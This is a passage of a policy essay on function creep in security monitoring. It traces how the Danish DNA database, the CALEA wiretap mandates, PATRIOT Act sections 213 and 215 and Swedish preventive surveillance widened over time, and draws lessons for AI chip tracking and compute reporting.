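# Function creep in security monitoring: the historical record and what it implies for AI chip tracking and compute reporting

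## What counts as function creep?

In 2000 the Danish police opened a DNA database for investigating a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Within months, officers on the island of Bornholm were using it to catch burglars, whom nobody had mentioned in six years of political debate about the database (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017, *Reassembling surveillance creep*).

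Function creep is the usual name for the gradual, contestable widening of a monitoring system beyond the purpose for which a government or company built or justified it. A system's founding purpose is the use given in the law and in the public case for the system when it was adopted. The law and the public case can differ. In Denmark, the public case was about murderers and rapists, but the wording of the law allowed much broader use.

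Most definitions are close to this one. *If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017), an essay by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, gives the most common definition as the gradual widening of a technology's use beyond its original purpose. In *It all happened so slowly*, an article on the Norwegian DNA database, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) use more neutral wording and include any change in a technology's use, especially additions. Neither definition explains why anyone should object when a system's uses expand.

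### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism, but none had analysed it. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

A system's proper activity is what it is for, which is narrower than what it can do. A university course page on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. A monitoring system's proper activity is harder to identify. The statute, the minister's speech and officers' daily use of the database may each suggest a different one, and someone has to decide which counts.

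"Imperceptibly transformative" describes a change in kind that looks like a change in degree or, in Koops's terms, a nonlinear change that appears linear. Each step on Bornholm was small. An officer picked up a cigarette butt at a burgled house, a laboratory extracted a DNA profile from it, and the national police stored the profile. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. A tool for solving murders had become mainly a tool for solving burglaries before parliament had voted on the matter.

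The label "function creep" is itself a criticism because the change it describes is "contestable". Koops notes that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, and a police chief could have called the Bornholm method an innovation instead. For Koops, people complain of function creep when a system has changed in kind and those responsible have not acknowledged that the change is big enough to need discussion. Anyone who uses the term is therefore making a factual claim and demanding a debate that did not take place.

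This makes function creep hard to measure. Two people can agree on everything that happened on Bornholm and still disagree about whether it was function creep, because one of them thinks the database was always for solving crimes in general. Bøge and Lauritsen avoid this problem by using "creep" to mean the spread and transformation of a surveillance technology, whether or not the result is bad. Their definition is easier to apply, but it doesn't explain why some expansions provoke an accusation of bad faith and others don't, which is what Koops was trying to explain.

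### Is changing function the normal condition?

Arif Kornweitz raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. He thinks Koops and most other writers wrongly treat function creep as an exception in systems that otherwise do what their designers intended. Designers build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can find new uses for them. In his view, repurposing is therefore how such systems normally work, and calling each instance "creep" falsely implies that somebody had the system under control.

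His main case concerns the World Food Programme, the United Nations food-aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. The agency announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics company with ties to intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the Americans and punish them. The agency said Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. The workers were in more danger even though the system's function had not changed.

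The case exposes a limit in Koops's definition, which requires an actual change in what a system does, but it is less clear that the case is function creep. The workers were endangered by a belief about how the database might come to serve someone else, and a concept that covers every imaginable use as well as every actual one cannot distinguish systems that widened from systems that did not. Widening is also less automatic than Kornweitz's account suggests. Seven European Union countries agreed in 2005 to link their police DNA databases, the plan became EU law in 2008, and the network was due to run by August 2011. Bøge and Lauritsen found it only partly working years later. Some governments could not secure a parliamentary majority, national DNA profiles were incompatible, and home-grown software had to be abandoned.

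Kornweitz's point about who sets the baseline is harder to answer. He argues that those with power over a system usually define its purpose, so people who complain of creep are judging the system by the norms of the powerful. This complicates any comparison of cases. A legislature that writes a very broad purpose into law can never be shown to have exceeded it, and a system with a narrow, honest mandate will look worse on paper than one whose founders allowed it to do almost anything.

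### What exactly widens

"The system expanded" can mean several different things. Six dimensions cover most of them, and the Danish database moved along at least five.

| Dimension | The change to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | New tasks | Serious crimes in 2000; burglary within months; later, drug dealing at Copenhagen's hash markets |
| Users | New agencies or countries with access | Danish police at first; later, other EU police forces able to order searches |
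| People covered | New groups in the data | About 400 people in January 2001; more than 110,000 by 2017 |
| Data collected | New kinds of information | Traces of saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles from burglary scenes |
| Thresholds | A lower bar for monitoring | From a list of grave offences to any charge carrying 18 months or more in prison |
| Safeguards | Weaker checks on the same power | In Sweden, the end in 2019 of a ban on giving police intelligence related to open criminal investigations |

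The dimensions can change separately. A database may cover many more people while its purpose stays the same, or cover the same people and gain a new set of users. Lowering a threshold usually adds people too, so a single amendment can appear in two rows.

In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), an essay for the law blog Verfassungsblog, Markus Naarttijärvi distinguishes three processes that critics tend to conflate. Naarttijärvi, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the growth of preventive surveillance in Sweden, reserves "function creep" for growth in scope, where more people, groups or kinds of activity come under surveillance.

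He uses "altered affordances" to mean that the same legal power reaches further because technology has changed. A power to see which numbers a person dialled revealed little in the 1960s, when it applied to a landline. The same category of data from a mobile phone can show where its owner is from minute to minute. He found that Swedish legislators kept repeating the old assessment of the intrusion on privacy almost word for word. A power can grow in this way without anyone deciding to expand it, which makes the growth easy to miss. Something similar happened on Bornholm. The older method of DNA analysis required a visible amount of blood or semen, which burglars seldom leave. A newer method worked on traces of saliva, so a rule about crime-scene samples suddenly became important in burglary cases.

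A safeguard rollback removes checks on a power while leaving its purpose roughly unchanged. In 2013 Sweden allowed its police and security service to direct the collection of signals intelligence (intercepted communications). As a safeguard, it barred police agencies from receiving intelligence on matters connected with ongoing criminal investigations. The government later decided that the bar was impractical, because reports on a terrorist plot would have to stop once suspicion was strong enough to open an investigation. In 2019 it replaced the bar with a rule against using the material in criminal investigations. That reasoning may be sound, but the original limit had helped make the power acceptable, and Naarttijärvi points out that European courts reviewing surveillance laws have tended to rely on such safeguards instead of setting outright limits. Few voters hear of such changes because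 they are so technical.

A system can also change without expanding. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls it "drift" when a system keeps the same overall role but performs it differently, shifting clearly toward one of its orientations. The paper argues that function creep does not explain this kind of change.

### Breach, unadvertised use and amendment

Complaints about function creep also mix up three legal situations, and the Danish database is useful for telling them apart.

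Until 2005, Danish police could not legally register a named person in the DNA database if that person was charged only with burglary. They took blood samples from people charged with burglary and compared the profiles with the database, but took care not to store them there.

The police did store unidentified profiles from burglary scenes. This was lawful from the first day, because the regulations restricted which people the police could register but let them store unidentified traces from any crime. The use was new to the public and to parliament, but an audit of whether the police were following the law would have found no violation.

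Then in 2005 parliament amended the law so that the police could register burglars, drug dealers and most others charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence. US legislatures have widened prescription-drug monitoring programmes in the same open way. States set up these databases as health-care tools for prescribers, and according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, state laws later gave law enforcement explicit access to them.

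The remedies differ because audits and penalties can deter a breach but not a use that the law already permits. Only tighter drafting at the start would have excluded such a use. Even then, a legislature can remove any limit in an ordinary statute by amending it.

Open amendment is a debatable case of function creep. On a strict reading of Koops, an amendment is not function creep if the legislature recognises that it is changing the system in kind and debates the change as such. Many amendments don't meet that condition, and a series of public votes can transform a system without any single vote being about the transformation. The Danish parliament voted after most police districts had already taken up the Bornholm method, so it largely ratified an existing practice. Legislators can also present a large step as a small one by pointing to the step before it. Naarttijärvi says the Swedish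 government did this in 2007, when it based wider counter-terrorism surveillance on a narrow power over foreigners awaiting deportation.

### Purpose limitation, and when expansion is justified

The main legal answer to function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. The rule is as old as data protection law, according to *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). In the European Union it rests on Article 8(2) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Purpose specification requires whoever collects personal data to state a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose at the outset. Compatible use requires later processing to stay consistent with that purpose. The law allows a new purpose if it is close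 enough to the old one, or if it has its own legal basis, such as the person's consent or scientific research.

A system can comply with purpose limitation at every stage and still end up with a very different function from the one it started with. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) points out that the GDPR does not define repurposing, so it is uncertain when an organisation has to test for compatibility. The paper argues that some changes to a system's data or algorithm should require a test even if its task stays the same, which would cover some of what Naarttijärvi calls altered affordances. Kornweitz adds that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override purpose limitation in the name of national security.

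Forbidding all expansion would not make sense either. Founders cannot foresee every good use of a system, and some uses they left out are hard to object to. The first success on Bornholm led to a man being charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft, and exchanging profiles with other countries helped connect a Danish man to a murder in Norway. A government that had to build a separate database for each new purpose might also end up holding more data about more people. Dahl and Sætnan ask which safeguards would make function creep governable, which assumes that some of it will happen. Koops, as Kornweitz reports, proposes a largely procedural remedy in which those who run a system regularly assess how it is working, argue openly that any change fits what the system is supposed to do, and make the change more acceptable where necessary. By that standard, using the Danish database for burglary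 cases may well have been sensible. The fault was that parliament considered the question only after the police had settled it in practice.

### Why the question arises for AI

Rules meant to prevent dangerous AI would create new monitoring systems, including compute reporting (a duty to tell an authority about large training runs, models or computing clusters) and location verification (a check on whether an AI chip is where its owner or exporter says it is). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups the potential benefits of computing oversight for governments into visibility, allocation and enforcement, and has a chapter on the risks and possible guardrails. Researchers are already studying wider uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) says existing instruments were designed for the training of models, and examines how monitoring could extend to inference, the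 running of a model after training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that controls built into chips to detect malicious computation could, at worst, give a government the option of watching all AI computing on those chips. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to trace AI agents in China to the people behind them, uses the term function creep for a drift from judicial tracing to routine administrative surveillance. It acknowledges that its technical constraints cannot prevent that drift on their own, and calls for an independent oversight body with real enforcement power, periodic review with sunset clauses (provisions that end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it), and published statistics on how often the authorities trace anyone.

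## What happened to telephone networks built for wiretapping?

American telephone companies have had to build wiretapping into their networks since the 1990s. Some proposals for AI chips would impose a similar duty, because they would also require private companies to maintain a monitoring function they have no commercial use for, so that the state can use it later.

Police could once tap a phone with little help, by finding the copper wire running to the caller's home and listening in. Digital networks made that much harder, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, quotes the law's aim in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025): "to preserve the ability of law enforcement officials to conduct authorized electronic surveillance".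 The police's legal power to listen comes from a 1968 crime statute and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and CALEA did not add to it, as Judge David Sentelle pointed out in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

### What CALEA required and left out

CALEA requires carriers to be capable of lawful interception, which means giving the authorities access to communications on a valid legal order. The FCC lists four duties. A carrier must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications and to supply call-identifying information, such as the number dialled, where it is reasonably available. It must be able to deliver both to the government. It must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the communications of people the order does not cover.

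Congress also set limits. Law enforcement agencies may not dictate or forbid any particular equipment design, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. The law exempts private networks and information services. Information services include storing, processing and retrieving information over a telecommunications link, and expressly include electronic messaging. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §1002*, a plain-language guide to the statute, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the means to undo it.

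These limits were part of a compromise. *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), a document from 3GPP, the international body that sets mobile-phone standards, describes Congress's aim as a balance between "a narrowly focused capability" for the police, the protection of privacy, and freedom to develop new services. CALEA's original purpose was therefore narrow both in the law and in the public argument for it.

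### From telephones to broadband

The first dispute was over how much data carriers had to hand over. The FBI wanted to add a "punch list" of capabilities to the industry's technical standard, and the FCC agreed to several. In August 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the standard's treatment of caller location and packet data but struck down four punch-list items (Khlopin, 2000, *D.C. Circuit CALEA Opinion Released*). The FCC reinstated all four in 2002 with a fuller explanation.

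A larger extension came after 2004, when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked the FCC to apply CALEA to internet services. They said providers without interception capabilities were already compromising surveillance. The FCC (2005) agreed and extended the law to companies that supply broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) confirmed that these providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply.

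CALEA exempted information services, and three years earlier the FCC had classed cable broadband as one under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defined the term almost identically. To get round this, the agency relied on a clause in CALEA that let it treat a company as a carrier if its service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if doing so was in the public interest. Broadband had replaced the phone lines that people used to dial up the internet, and internet telephony had replaced ordinary calls. The FCC reasoned that broadband was a hybrid, with a transmission part that CALEA covered and an information part that it did not. A provider's email storage and web hosting stayed exempt.

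Universities and other groups sued, and in June 2006 the appeals court upheld the order by two votes to one. Sentelle applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if another reading was better. He thought it reasonable to read a law-enforcement statute more broadly than a deregulatory one. In his dissent, Judge Harry Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". He argued that every information service travels over telecommunications, so if an agency could separate out the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exemption for information services would cover nothing. He accepted that internet telephony could be covered, since it did the same job as a telephone. Pete Yost of the Associated Press reported that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also objected, complaining that the ruling stretched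 a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006".

Whether this was function creep depends on how CALEA's original purpose is defined. The FCC acted in public, after receiving thousands of pages of comments from more than 40 parties, and it used a clause that Congress had written to let CALEA keep up with technology. If the purpose was to preserve the police's ability to carry out wiretap orders, the FCC's decision was consistent with it. Edwards and Leahy saw the exemption as part of the purpose, which would mean that the FCC removed a limit only Congress could remove. Their reading of the text seems stronger for broadband, and the majority did not claim that the FCC's reading was the best one. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, so a court hearing a similar case for the first time today would have to decide which reading was right.

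### The growing list of wiretap offences

CALEA governs what a network can do, while the 1968 statute lists the crimes for which a federal judge may order a wiretap. Congress had presented the statute largely as a way to fight organised crime, and the original list already included murder, kidnapping, bribery, gambling and drug dealing. Later Congresses added alien smuggling and passport fraud in 1996, terrorism and computer fraud in 2001, and criminal antitrust offences in 2006. In 1986 Congress also extended the statute to electronic communications such as email, and let prosecutors seek orders to intercept them for any federal felony.

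Most U.S. wiretaps are now used in drug cases. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Narcotics were the most serious offence in 51% of applications, and 83% involved drugs, either alone or with other offences. In the early 1970s, the leading offence was illegal gambling. The original law allowed wiretaps for both crimes, so the shift did not require Congress to amend it.

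The trend in the share of wiretap applications involving drugs is hard to read because the share depends heavily on how it is measured. Privacy SOS quotes an official figure of 87% for 2012, counting only applications with drugs as the most serious offence. Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses in the US* puts the 2019 share at 39% by the same measure, but at 76% with combined offences included. Conspiracy was the most serious offence in another 13% of the 2019 applications, and many of those may well have been drug conspiracies. The fall from 87% to 39% is therefore weak evidence that the police have turned to other crimes.

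The number of wiretaps has dropped more clearly, from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025. The latest drop is partly because the DEA had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. Still, a longer list of offences did not bring more wiretaps over that decade. The report leaves out stored messages and location records obtained from companies, as well as foreign-intelligence surveillance, so the drop doesn't show that the police watched fewer people overall.

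### The Clipper chip

The limits in CALEA have hindered investigators most when communications are encrypted. Officials encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

The Clinton administration had tried to prevent this situation before CALEA passed. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device designed by the National Security Agency. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. The scheme was voluntary for private companies, but officials hoped government purchasing would make it the standard. Critics expected a legal mandate to follow.

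The Clipper chip never became a standard in practice. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose encryption keys were held by the U.S. government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. Few people bought the phones, and by 1996 the plan had effectively failed. Congress has left CALEA's encryption exemption in place for more than thirty years, even though it now hinders the police far more than it did at first. Its survival is evidence against the idea that every limit on a monitoring system eventually gives way.

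### When outsiders take over the system

Somebody with legal authority decided on each of the changes described so far. But people without authorisation can also use an interception function. This is better described as capture by outsiders than as function creep, because there is no gradual widening for anyone to contest. Like function creep, though, it follows from the decision to build the function.

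The clearest case is from Greece, where unknown intruders tapped around 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network from about the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers and senior military officers. The network's Ericsson switches came with lawful-interception functions. Vodafone Greece had not bought the separate software for managing and logging their use, so the functions were inactive until the intruders secretly turned them on. The government told the public in February 2006, and Greece's communications-privacy regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. CALEA did not apply in Greece, but the case shows that an interception function can be dangerous even if the operator never uses it.

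The American case is larger and less clear-cut. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into major telecoms companies. That November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) jointly said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* adds that, according to US officials, the hackers targeted nine companies and stole audio intercepts.

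Official findings show that the Salt Typhoon hackers took material connected with court-ordered surveillance, among other things. People often cite the case as proof that mandated wiretap systems let the hackers in, but nobody has shown this publicly. In its 2025 order, the FCC attributed the break-ins to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses in the companies' networks, which could have existed without CALEA. A network with no interception function would still have held the call records. On this evidence, the mandate increased what the hackers could steal.

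In February 2026 a senior FBI cyber official said the threat was "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026). That same month the FBI found signs of an intrusion into one of its own surveillance systems. A source cited in *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) said the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more limited account, in which the system held records of whom investigation subjects had contacted and personal data about them, but not the content of their calls. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident". Unnamed officials blamed China, but Reid and colleagues found no clear link to Salt Typhoon.

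Better rules on official use would have stopped none of these intrusions, because the intruders bypassed legal authorisation altogether. Preventing capture requires securing the wiretapping function or not building it. The US government has struggled with security. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) says that a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's networks in June 2022, and that CISA kept the report from the public for four years. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. Under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling that November, saying that a law about allowing wiretaps in one part of a network could not dictate how carriers managed the rest, and that carriers' voluntary improvements were working better. Commissioner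 Anna Gomez responded that the hack had shown "just how few incentives exist" for companies to fix such weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

The FCC read CALEA broadly in 2005, when it decided who had to make interception possible, but narrowly in 2025, when it decided how far carriers had to go to keep intruders out. Each reading may be defensible, but together they left carriers with a broader duty to provide access than to secure that access against intruders.

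### Which dimensions moved

CALEA and the 1968 wiretap statute widened in different ways, and treating them as one system would hide this.

| Dimension | CALEA | The 1968 wiretap statute |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Unchanged: carrying out lawful surveillance orders | Wider: many new offences |
| Users | No new class of official user | More states, as the statute allowed from the start |
| People covered | Wider: broadband and internet-telephone customers | No general widening, and fewer wiretaps since 2015 |
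| Data collected | Wider: internet traffic and the punch-list items | Wider: electronic communications from 1986 |
| Thresholds | Unchanged: a valid legal order | Lower for electronic communications, where any federal felony is enough |
| Safeguards | Mixed: the information-services exemption shrank, the encryption exemption held, and the 2025 security duty lasted ten months | Largely intact: a judge's order, a 30-day limit with renewals, and public statistics |

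Salt Typhoon and the Greek intruders do not belong in the row for users because no official gave them access. Congress made most of the official changes to the wiretap statute by amending it openly. But CALEA's biggest expansion came when a regulator interpreted a clause that Congress had included to keep the law from going out of date. A legislature that wants a monitoring law to keep pace with technology will be tempted to write a similar clause, and whoever interprets it may then decide how much protection the law's exemptions give.

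## How were surveillance powers passed against terrorism later used?

CALEA served criminal investigations of every kind, but governments have sought other surveillance powers specifically to counter terrorism. That single purpose gives a clearer baseline for judging how the powers were later used. Two American powers, one Swedish power and one British power had quite different histories.

| Power | Founding purpose | Later use | Time between | Who decided |
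|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 213 (US, 2001) | In law, any federal crime; in the public case, mainly terrorism | Mostly drug investigations | Under two years | Congress, in the original text; then prosecutors and judges, case by case |
| Section 215 (US, 2001) | Records for particular terrorism and foreign-intelligence investigations | Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Under five years | Government lawyers and a secret court |
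| Preventive surveillance (Sweden, 1973) | A few foreign terrorism suspects whom Sweden could not deport | Citizens too, for a growing list of crimes | 34 years | Parliament |
| Section 44 (UK, 2000) | In law, any area where police thought it "expedient" against terrorism; in the public case, short-term emergencies | Continuous use across London | None | Police chiefs, with ministers' approval |

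### Secret searches under section 213

Police who search an American home under a warrant normally have to leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for anything they take. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets a judge postpone that notice. Officers can then search a house while the occupants are out and tell them a month or more later. The judge needs reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice might have a bad result, such as a suspect fleeing or serious harm to the investigation.

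The Justice Department told Congress that it needed to delay notice of searches so it could pursue terrorism cases "without tipping off terrorists", as the digital-rights group EFF recounted in 2014. But the text covered every federal crime. Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, found that Congress had considered the same power in methamphetamine legislation in 2000 and dropped it. Several members noticed in 2001 that the provision reached well beyond terrorism. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center, asked what delayed notice in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism. Senator Orrin Hatch replied that the bill only codified what courts already allowed.

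Hatch was partly right. Judges had approved a few such searches since the 1980s, and the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) describes two leading cases, both about suspected methamphetamine production. But the appeals courts disagreed about how strong a reason the police needed, and Witmer-Rich points out that Congress adopted the less demanding approach.

Section 213 was soon used outside terrorism cases. According to an account quoted in Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*, the Justice Department acknowledged in an October 2003 letter that it had used the section in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism. In 2005 Congress ordered the federal courts to publish yearly figures on its use. The totals below appear to combine requests for new warrants with requests to extend the delay on old ones.

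| Fiscal year | Requests | Drugs | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 (0.5%) |
| 2020 | 31,116 | 71% of warrants | Fewer than 250 |

The first three rows come from EFF's count. The last row combines the totals in the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020* with the Congressional Research Service's figure for terrorism investigations. Requests have since fallen to 16,987 for warrants and 9,328 for extensions, according to the *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drugs accounted for 72% of the warrants, fraud for 6% and weapons for 5%. Judges refused 73 of the warrant requests, fewer than one in 200.

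These figures are good evidence of which crimes police investigate with delayed notice. They don't reliably show how often officers secretly enter homes, because Witmer-Rich warns that the totals probably mix physical searches with GPS tracking, phone location tracking and email searches. Police previously did some of that monitoring without a warrant, so part of the increase may come from police now asking a judge for permission, which would be an improvement in oversight.

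Whether section 213 is a case of function creep depends on whether its original purpose is judged by the text of the law or by how it was presented to the public. The law has allowed drug searches since October 2001, as opponents in Congress pointed out before the vote, so its legal purpose never widened. But the public case for it was counter-terrorism, and within a few years it had become a drug-enforcement power. Even that overstates the change a little, because officials also defended section 213 as a tidying-up of existing practice, which included drug cases.

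The promise that these searches would be rare held up worst. James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, said in 2006 that the police should use them only "when it really, really matters". Witmer-Rich estimates that federal courts issued fewer than 100 delayed-notice warrants a year from 2002 to 2005, compared with 5,601 in 2012. The statute did not limit the number. Congress had also left section 213 out of the sunset clause that covered other parts of the Act, so supporters never had to defend the power again to keep it. Congress tightened the power slightly in the 2005 amendments, removing the risk of delaying a trial as a ground for secrecy and setting a guideline of 90 days for extensions.

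### How "relevant" came to mean nearly everything

Section 215 of the same Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for an order to obtain "any tangible things" needed for a terrorism or foreign-intelligence investigation. The previous law had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, and only the records of suspected foreign agents. Critics in 2001 worried about library records, but few people imagined that one order could cover millions of phone customers.

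The National Security Agency (NSA) was already collecting phone records in bulk by then, on the president's authority and without a court order. In March 2006 Congress tried to restrict section 215 with an amendment requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records sought were relevant to an authorised investigation. Two months later, the surveillance court accepted the government's argument that practically all phone records met this test, which gave the NSA's existing programme a legal basis in section 215.

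The records listed the numbers on each call, its time and length, and technical identifiers, but not what was said. Midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, a summary of the court case that followed, explains how analysts used them. An analyst began with a "seed", a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism, and ran a query to find every number in contact with it, which was the first hop. A second hop collected those numbers' contacts, and the NSA originally allowed a third. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three hops from a single seed would reach about a million numbers.

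The argument about relevance depended on this method. Nobody could know in advance which records would connect a suspect to an accomplice, so the government said it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Almost any large set of personal data could count as relevant by the same reasoning.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a secret order to Verizon leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorise the programme (Second Circuit, 2015). Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that the government had conceded that most of the records were not directly relevant to anything. He summarised its position as being that the records might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future" (quoted in Steptoe, *Second Circuit Declares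 NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*). The government also argued that Congress had endorsed its reading of section 215 by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. The judges rejected this argument because many members of Congress and the entire public had not known about the programme.

The court ruled only on the statute and left the constitutional questions open. According to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*, the court also refused to stop the collection immediately, since section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed on 2 June, banned bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. With a court order, the NSA could still obtain the records of a specific number and its contacts up to two hops away.

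The surveillance court let the bulk programme restart for a 180-day transition, and the appeals court declined to interfere. In its later opinion, quoted in emptywheel's *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015), the appeals court said Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'". But because Congress chose to ban bulk collection outright, it is less certain how much the term "relevance" still restricts collection by itself.

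The replacement programme was narrower, but it still collected more than 530 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, under orders that covered 40 targets, according to official statistics. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received since 2015, because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to hold. It shut the programme down in early 2019. Section 215 itself lapsed on 15 March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, and the narrower law from before 2001 came back into force. Investigators could still use the lapsed power in investigations that were already open.

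The section 215 case fits Koops's definition better than section 213 does. The stated purpose remained counter-terrorism, but the people covered changed from those connected with an investigation to almost anyone with a phone. The change was also hidden, because the order, the legal argument and the court's approval were secret. Nadler could object to section 213 before Congress passed it, but the public could not object to bulk collection until seven years after the court approved it. Once people could contest the programme, it shrank within two and a half years.

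### Sweden's three-decade firewall

In 1973 Sweden adopted a law on foreigners whom the authorities believed to belong to terrorist organisations and wanted to deport, but could not send home because they would be in danger there. The law allowed the police to monitor them, and to tap their phones with a court's permission, without the suspicion of a specific crime that Swedish law normally required. It applied to no more than three people in a typical year. Parliament accepted this departure from ordinary legal safeguards only because the group was so small and already subject to deportation.

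That limit held even after Prime Minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986. A parliamentary committee considered extending the measures to Swedish citizens and to foreigners not facing deportation, but concluded in 1988 that further exceptions were "out of the question". A second committee said in 1989 that using such vague grounds against serious crime in general would be "extremely dubious" in principle. Both refused even though they knew, according to Markus Naarttijärvi's essay for Verfassungsblog, that terrorist attacks were frequent at the time.

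Parliament changed course in 2007, after the attacks in the United States, Madrid and London. A new law let the Swedish Security Service use preventive surveillance against anyone, citizen or foreigner, if there was particular reason to assume that the person would commit terrorism or certain other crimes against national security. The government deliberately required evidence about the individual, so that membership of an organisation would not be enough.

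An official evaluation later found this standard hard to meet. Evidence strong enough to satisfy it was usually strong enough to open an ordinary criminal investigation, so the preventive power had little use. In 2015 parliament replaced the standard with a "significant risk" that the person would engage in serious crime. For a person in an organisation that posed such a risk, it was enough that they might be likely to support its criminal activities. These changes considerably weakened the individual assessment that had distinguished the 2007 law from the 1973 one.

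A separate Swedish law in 2012 went beyond terrorism and national security. It let law enforcement agencies obtain past communications data, including the locations of phones, if the data was of "particular importance" for preventing or detecting crimes punishable by two years or more in prison. The agencies did not need any particular level of suspicion against anyone, and they approved their own requests. The government reasoned that courts were less suited to intelligence work because there were no opposing parties to hear. In 2019 Sweden moved the decision to prosecutors because the European Court of Justice had required approval by a court or an independent authority. In October 2023 Sweden extended preventive surveillance to serious crime by criminal networks, which brought in much of what the 1989 committee had warned against.

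The 1973 law didn't lead automatically to the 2007 law, although critics of surveillance could cite this history as a slippery slope. The powers were not expanded for 34 years, and two committees considered the next step and rejected it. The 1973 law mattered mainly as a precedent, which the government cited in 2007 once the political mood had changed. The later changes were all public acts of parliament, unlike the secret reinterpretation of section 215.

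### Section 44 and the whole of London

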